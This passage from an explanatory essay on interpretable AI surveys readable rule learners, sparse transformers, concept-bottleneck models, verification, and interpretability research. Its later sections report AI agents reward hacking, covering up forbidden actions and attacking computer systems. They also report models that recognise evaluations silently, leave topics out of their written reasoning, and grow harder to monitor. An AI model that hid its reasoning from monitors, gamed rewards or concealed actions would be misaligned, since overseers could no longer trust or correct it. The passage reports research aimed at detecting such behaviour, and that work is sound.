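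All of this assumes that something else has already found the objects. Delfosse and colleagues used OCAtari, a tool that reads object positions almost perfectly from the game's memory, which a robot with a camera can't do. When they made the extractor miss 5 per cent of objects and blurred the positions by a few pixels, the agents still learned about as well on every game except Kangaroo, but these agents chose actions with the neural network, not the tree. The list of objects also leaves out things like the walls of Ms. Pac-Man's maze, so a tree built on it could not show how an agent takes them into account.

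### When a clear model made errors harder to catch

Delfosse and colleagues were specialists looking for problems. An experiment with ordinary users of a model had a less encouraging result. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that added up amounts for each apartment's features, including $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

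Participants saw a version of the formula with either two or eight features. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the formula.

People who saw the two-feature formula and its weights were best at guessing its predictions, which made it the most simulatable in Lipton's terms. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

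The important test was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then varied the experiment to find out why:

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did visible weights make people correct the error less? |
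|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | original version | yes |
| 2 | 750 | prices a tenth as high | yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | people made their own estimates first | no significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | half saw a warning about the odd apartment | yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

The researchers' explanation is information overload: people who were busy with the weights may not have noticed that the apartment was strange. Another possibility is anchoring, which means sticking too closely to a number you already have in mind. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the formula's prediction before giving their own estimate, and those who could see the weights would have guessed a high number. But the effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, which left out this step, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

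The effect depended on how unusual the apartment was. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people deviated from the formula's prediction. The participants were also members of the public using a pricing formula, not a policy learned from reward, so specialists reading a decision tree might do better.

The visible weights helped the researchers notice that the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartments on which it failed. They write that finding such cases would have been harder with an opaque model. The formula therefore helped people who studied it in advance but hindered people who used it one case at a time. For reinforcement learners, studying the policy in advance is usually the more realistic kind of oversight. A Pong player, for example, makes several decisions a second,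 too many for anyone to approve individually.

### Traffic lights that learned in simulation

A classifier system that controls traffic lights needs more protection than one that plays games. In *Organic Traffic Control*, Prothmann (2011) developed a modified XCS for this job at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Each rule specifies a range of traffic for every group of signals, a signal plan, and the expected average delay for drivers. For example, a rule might give the north 55 seconds of green and the east 25 when 600 to 800 vehicles an hour arrive from the north and 200 to 400 from the east.

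An ordinary XCS creates some rules at random and tries them out. Prothmann ruled this out for a real junction because most random signal plans would cause drastically longer delays. His system always uses the plan with the best expected result. When no rule covers the current traffic, it does the following:

1. It finds the existing rule designed for the most similar traffic and makes a copy with a wider range.
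2. It checks that this rule's plan has enough capacity for the traffic, and tries other rules if it doesn't. If none will do, it uses a default plan.
3. Meanwhile, an evolutionary algorithm generates new plans and tests them in a traffic simulator.
4. The best plan becomes a new rule, with the simulated delay as its first prediction.

After using a plan on the street, the system would measure the actual delay and update the rule. A plan that did well only because of a simulator error would lose its good score, though it would delay some drivers first.

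The algorithm also can't produce a plan with an illegally short green light. It sets each phase of the lights with the formula

green time = minimum + share × (cycle − changeover time − sum of all minimums)

Suppose a 90-second cycle has two phases, each with a minimum of 10 seconds, and needs 10 seconds for changeovers. That leaves 60 seconds to divide. If the algorithm gives three quarters of that time to one phase and one quarter to the other, they get 55 and 25 seconds in total. Each phase gets its minimum whatever shares the algorithm chooses. A traffic engineer sets these limits, and the ordinary traffic-light controller's built-in protection still prevents conflicting streams of traffic from getting a green light at the same time.

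None of these safeguards requires anyone to read the rules, and a neural network that chose among the same tested plans could have the same protection. The rules' one advantage is that their ranges specify the traffic each plan is meant for. When traffic falls outside every range, the system detects that it needs a new plan, whereas a standard network would produce an answer without any such signal. But a computer checks the ranges, so this advantage comes from the structure of the rules and doesn't depend on people reading them.

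A badly chosen goal would still be a problem. Prothmann's system minimises the average delay per vehicle. Suppose 900 cars an hour use a main road and wait 20 seconds each, while 100 use a side road and wait 80 seconds. The average is 26 seconds. A plan that cuts the main-road wait to 12 seconds and raises the side-road wait to 140 lowers the average to 24.8, so the system would select it. Engineers can give particular queues extra weight, but they have to anticipate the problem or notice the long waits.

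The press article *Organic traffic lights* (2009) describes "tests at busy junctions in Hamburg" that reduced stops and journey times. In Prothmann's thesis, the Hamburg tests took place in a simulator, although the article's wording suggests a trial on real streets. He modelled two of the city's junctions from detailed site plans and used traffic counts from an ordinary working day. He discussed what a real installation would need, but the experiments he reports do not include one.

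Other rule-based learners did run on real equipment, such as SAMUEL's robots, but we can't tell from the robots' success rates whether anyone prevented an accident by reading the rules. Nor can we tell from the long commercial record of fuzzy controllers, because it mostly concerns hand-written rules.

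## Can large AI models be built to be interpretable?

Researchers have built small language models that are partly interpretable by design, but nobody has built a highly capable one that people can fully understand. The best-known argument for trying to build one comes from work on much simpler models, some of them rule lists short enough to fit on an index card.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

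Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and banks should use models that people can read, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched the opaque model in every case could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong in some cases. If the explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, a judge can't tell whether a particular defendant's case is in the other 10 per cent.

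An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly but misdescribe how the model works. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. An explanation that uses race might predict the model's outputs well, even though the model never uses race.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 factors. She compared it with a list of rules learned by a program called CORELS:

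1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar error rates. The list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, the chance that a form with 130 of them contains at least one error is

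1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

fraction of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least one case in a hundred to be worth adding. CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute and proved that no other list does better on this measure. The genetic algorithm in a classifier system provides no such proof, so its users can't tell whether 400 rules are necessary or the result of a poor search.

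COMPAS is a weak comparison, however, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Two of her other examples are more informative. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different learning algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on the same data, but reading the results helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions significantly. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, readable models did as well as opaque ones, although the organisers had asked only for opaque models with explanations.

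### What her evidence covers

These cases all use tables of records whose columns mean something to people, such as age or number of prior offences. Each case needs one decision, and the records contain the right answer. Rudin makes her strongest claims about accuracy for this kind of data, and doesn't discuss language models or agents that learn from reward.

She does discuss images, where a rule about individual pixels would be useless. Her colleagues built networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. One such network identified a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resembled stored examples. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But a neural network still computes the resemblance, so a reader can see which parts matched but not why.

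Rudin also gives a general reason to expect readable models in many fields. When data is limited, many different models are usually almost equally accurate. She calls these the Rashomon set, and if the set is large, it probably includes a readable model. The argument is most convincing when very different algorithms get similar scores, as they did on the New York data. It is weaker for language, where large networks perform far better than anything simpler, so every model in the set may be enormous.

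*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that nobody can add built-in interpretability to an existing system. It also cites a study of two public-policy problems, in which readable models were not necessarily easier to explain than opaque ones.

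Rudin's argument has another gap. She shows that a separate explanation can't be complete, but an incomplete one can still answer a particular question. The tree left out much of what the Pong-playing network did, but it revealed that the network relied on its opponent's paddle, and the researchers could check this by hiding the paddle. Without such a check, her warning should be taken seriously. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) takes the other side of the debate, but it acknowledges a study in which explanation tools produced reassuring accounts of untrained models.

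### Weight-sparse transformers

Large language models are transformers, networks that predict the next token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. Every layer reads from and writes to a shared list of numbers. In an ordinary transformer nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron reads the whole list, and a single concept may be spread over many neurons that also serve other functions.

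Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this by forcing most weights to zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others.

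They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it alone, which they called a circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer that predicted code equally well.

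The quotation-mark circuit works like this:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, and the model writes the matching mark.

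The circuit has nine connections. When the researchers disabled it and left the rest of the network alone, the model did badly on the task, so the model was using the circuit.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0, a list inside another list, which has two opening brackets, averages 0.2 after 10 tokens, compared with 0.1 for a simple list. After 40 tokens the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore mistake long nested lists for simple ones, and it did. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake.

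This is better evidence for reading a model than the corridor experiments with ZCS, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict a fault they hadn't yet seen, then found it in models they hadn't read. But the fault was in a very simple skill, and the researchers chose the three circuits they studied closely because those circuits looked simple. Even so, each circuit took a researcher about a day.

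The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary transformers of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making the models larger improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models will probably never match the most capable ones, though they hope to build some as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

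One way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to study an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained pairs of models together, with "bridges" that translate the internal activity of one into that of the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one, then translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. The researchers suggest using this method on narrow topics that matter for safety, such as deception, but so far they have tried it only on tasks like this one.

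*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models. But a weight can do different jobs in different circuits, so an explanation that is right for one kind of text may be incomplete for another.

### Models with named concepts

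A concept-bottleneck model makes its decision in two stages. It first scores the input on concepts that people have named, and then combines the scores. Suppose a model judges restaurant reviews by two concepts, "rude staff" with a weight of −2 and "good food" with a weight of 1.5. If a review scores 0.9 on the first and 0.4 on the second, the total is

0.9 × (−2) + 0.4 × 1.5 = −1.2

The model classifies the review as negative, and anyone can see that the staff were the reason. The SCoBots that played Pong had the same basic structure, with objects and distances as their concepts.

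Concept bottleneck models need someone to supply the concepts and label examples of them. Li and Huai's *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) says the expert labour this takes has kept such models from spreading. Language models can label examples more cheaply, but they make mistakes, so Li and Huai estimate each label's uncertainty and account for it during training. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) ties individual neurons in a language model to named concepts without using labels from another language model. The method worked on collections of more than 500,000 texts and can also generate text.

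Sorting reviews may need only a few dozen concepts, while writing about any subject at all needs far more than anyone could list. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) deals with this by dividing the model's internal state into three parts:

state = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Each active concept adds its own list of numbers to the state, multiplied by how active it is. If "legal language" is a known concept with an activity of 0.8, setting its activity to 0 removes exactly what the concept contributed, but information about legal language may survive in the other two parts. Training rewards the model for predicting text and for recognising the known concepts in labelled passages. The model discovers the unknown concepts itself, so a person has to work out afterwards what they mean, as Tesauro did with TD-Gammon's hidden units. Such a model is therefore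 more readable when the named concepts account for more of its behaviour.

Designers can add concepts at many other points. *From Found to Designed* (2026) surveys the options but does not recommend one, because the choice depends on how much computation is available, whether someone will need to audit the model later, and how much its developers are willing to change its architecture.

### Checking instead of reading

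A proof can establish that a system is safe even if nobody understands how the system works. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed building on this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the risk, that the AI meets the specification in that world model

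They argue that developers of sufficiently powerful systems should have to provide such evidence themselves, because critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards.

VIPER's toy Pong player is a small example. The world model was the straight-line motion of the ball, the specification was that the ball must never get past the paddle, and a solver produced the proof. The world model was exact because the researchers had defined the game. There is no such exact model for an AI assistant that talks to millions of people, and "do no serious harm" has no agreed mathematical definition.

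A flawed specification causes the same trouble as a flawed reward. If engineers had specified only a maximum average delay for the traffic lights, a verifier would have approved the plan that made the side road wait 140 seconds. People would therefore have to read the specification and the world model carefully instead of the AI.

In 2026, AI agents at Anthropic and the company Axiom Math produced computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. These results suggest that finding a proof may soon be easier than stating exactly what to prove, but mathematicians had already stated those theorems exactly.

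The proof would also have to cover the AI itself. In 2018, a verification tool could take minutes to check one limited property of a small Pong network. It may be more practical to have a large model write an ordinary program for a well-defined job and then verify the program. This would bring back rules and short programs as the things to verify.

### Studying opaque models after training

Most researchers who study large models accept that the models are opaque and try to find out what happens inside them. For several years, the most ambitious teams hoped to break a whole network down into understandable parts, but two leading groups have moved away from that goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that the Google DeepMind team he leads was prioritising problems where it could measure progress on current models. He pointed to research on whether a Claude model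 recognised that it was being tested, in which simply adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that the team is concerned models will do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to improve monitors that inspect their internal activity directly. The team also wants to find out what was happening inside Claude and other AI systems when they attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

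The simplest tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for one thing. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when an agent is cheating to get its reward and that use little enough compute to run while the agent works. But someone has to decide what a probe should look for, so a probe wouldn't have found the Pong shortcut unless a researcher had already suspected something like it.

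Other tools produce text, which can reveal things researchers didn't expect. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the snapshot from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

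Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation but its output didn't mention this. Rudin's objection applies here too, because training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, and a description could help with reconstruction while misleading a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues responded by confirming their findings with independent methods.

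Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a much simpler readout, a "lens" that uses a single linear calculation at each layer to list the concepts the model represents there. It can reveal intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, but it doesn't explain how the model gets from one step to the next.

### Written reasoning

Current models also often write out their reasoning before they act, in text that anyone can read. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring this text for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that this might not remain possible.

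Their warning now looks justified. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

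One reason is that models need to write down less of their working. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that in AISI's tests GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a particular topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

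A model's written reasoning is much easier to read than a population of 400 rules. In a classifier system, however, the rules and their scores determine the action. Written reasoning may influence a model's answer, but the network can also do part of the computation without writing it down, so a reader may understand every sentence and still miss something important to the answer.

### How far the comparison with rule learners holds

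Sparse and concept-based language models have three of the old problems, one of which is size. A circuit with nine connections is as easy to follow as a short rule list. But if a sparse model had 10 million nonzero weights and a person spent ten seconds on each, reading them all would take about 14 years of full-time work, not counting time to think about how they interact.

Another difficulty is that people must supply the concepts, as they did for fuzzy and relational learners. The named part of a concept-bottleneck model needs a name and examples for each concept. The names can also mislead, as GARIC's labels did after tuning. For example, a neuron called "rude staff" may respond to something else in texts unlike its training examples.

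The third is that interpretability can lower performance or require much more computation. Readable trees for the more complex simulated robots earned much lower rewards than the networks they copied. Sparse transformers can match an ordinary model's ability, but only with at least a hundred times the computation. A developer could use that computation to train a far stronger opaque model instead, and Sutton's bitter lesson suggests that most would.

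The main cause of the classifier systems' early decline doesn't apply to sparse transformers or concept-bottleneck models, though. Holland's systems often failed because they gave credit to the wrong rules and then bred new rules from them. The newer models learn by gradient descent, like other networks, and the sparse ones failed to scale mainly because they needed too much computation. Fuzzy and relational learners are closer precedents, since they could learn well but depended on human descriptions or needed too much computation as tasks grew.

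The biggest difference from the 1980s is that AI can now read and write rules itself. A thousand copies of a language model, each spending ten seconds per weight, could go through those 10 million weights in about 28 hours. Gao and colleagues expect that people may need such automated help to understand large circuits. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) plans to train a model on many experiments with another model, so that it can answer questions such as whether the other model has a goal it wouldn't admit to. Language models can also label concepts, and they already write game-playing policies as ordinary code.

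But this means trusting one opaque model's account of another. People can check a sample of the explanations by hand, or test their predictions, as the OpenAI researchers did with long nested lists. Such checks are harder when the explanation concerns rare behaviour, or when the model under study can detect that it is being tested. If the model that writes a program and the model that reviews it had similar training, they may also miss the same mistakes. A program can replace the model only if it can do the same job. Readable programs can play small text games, but nobody has found one that can hold an open-ended conversation.
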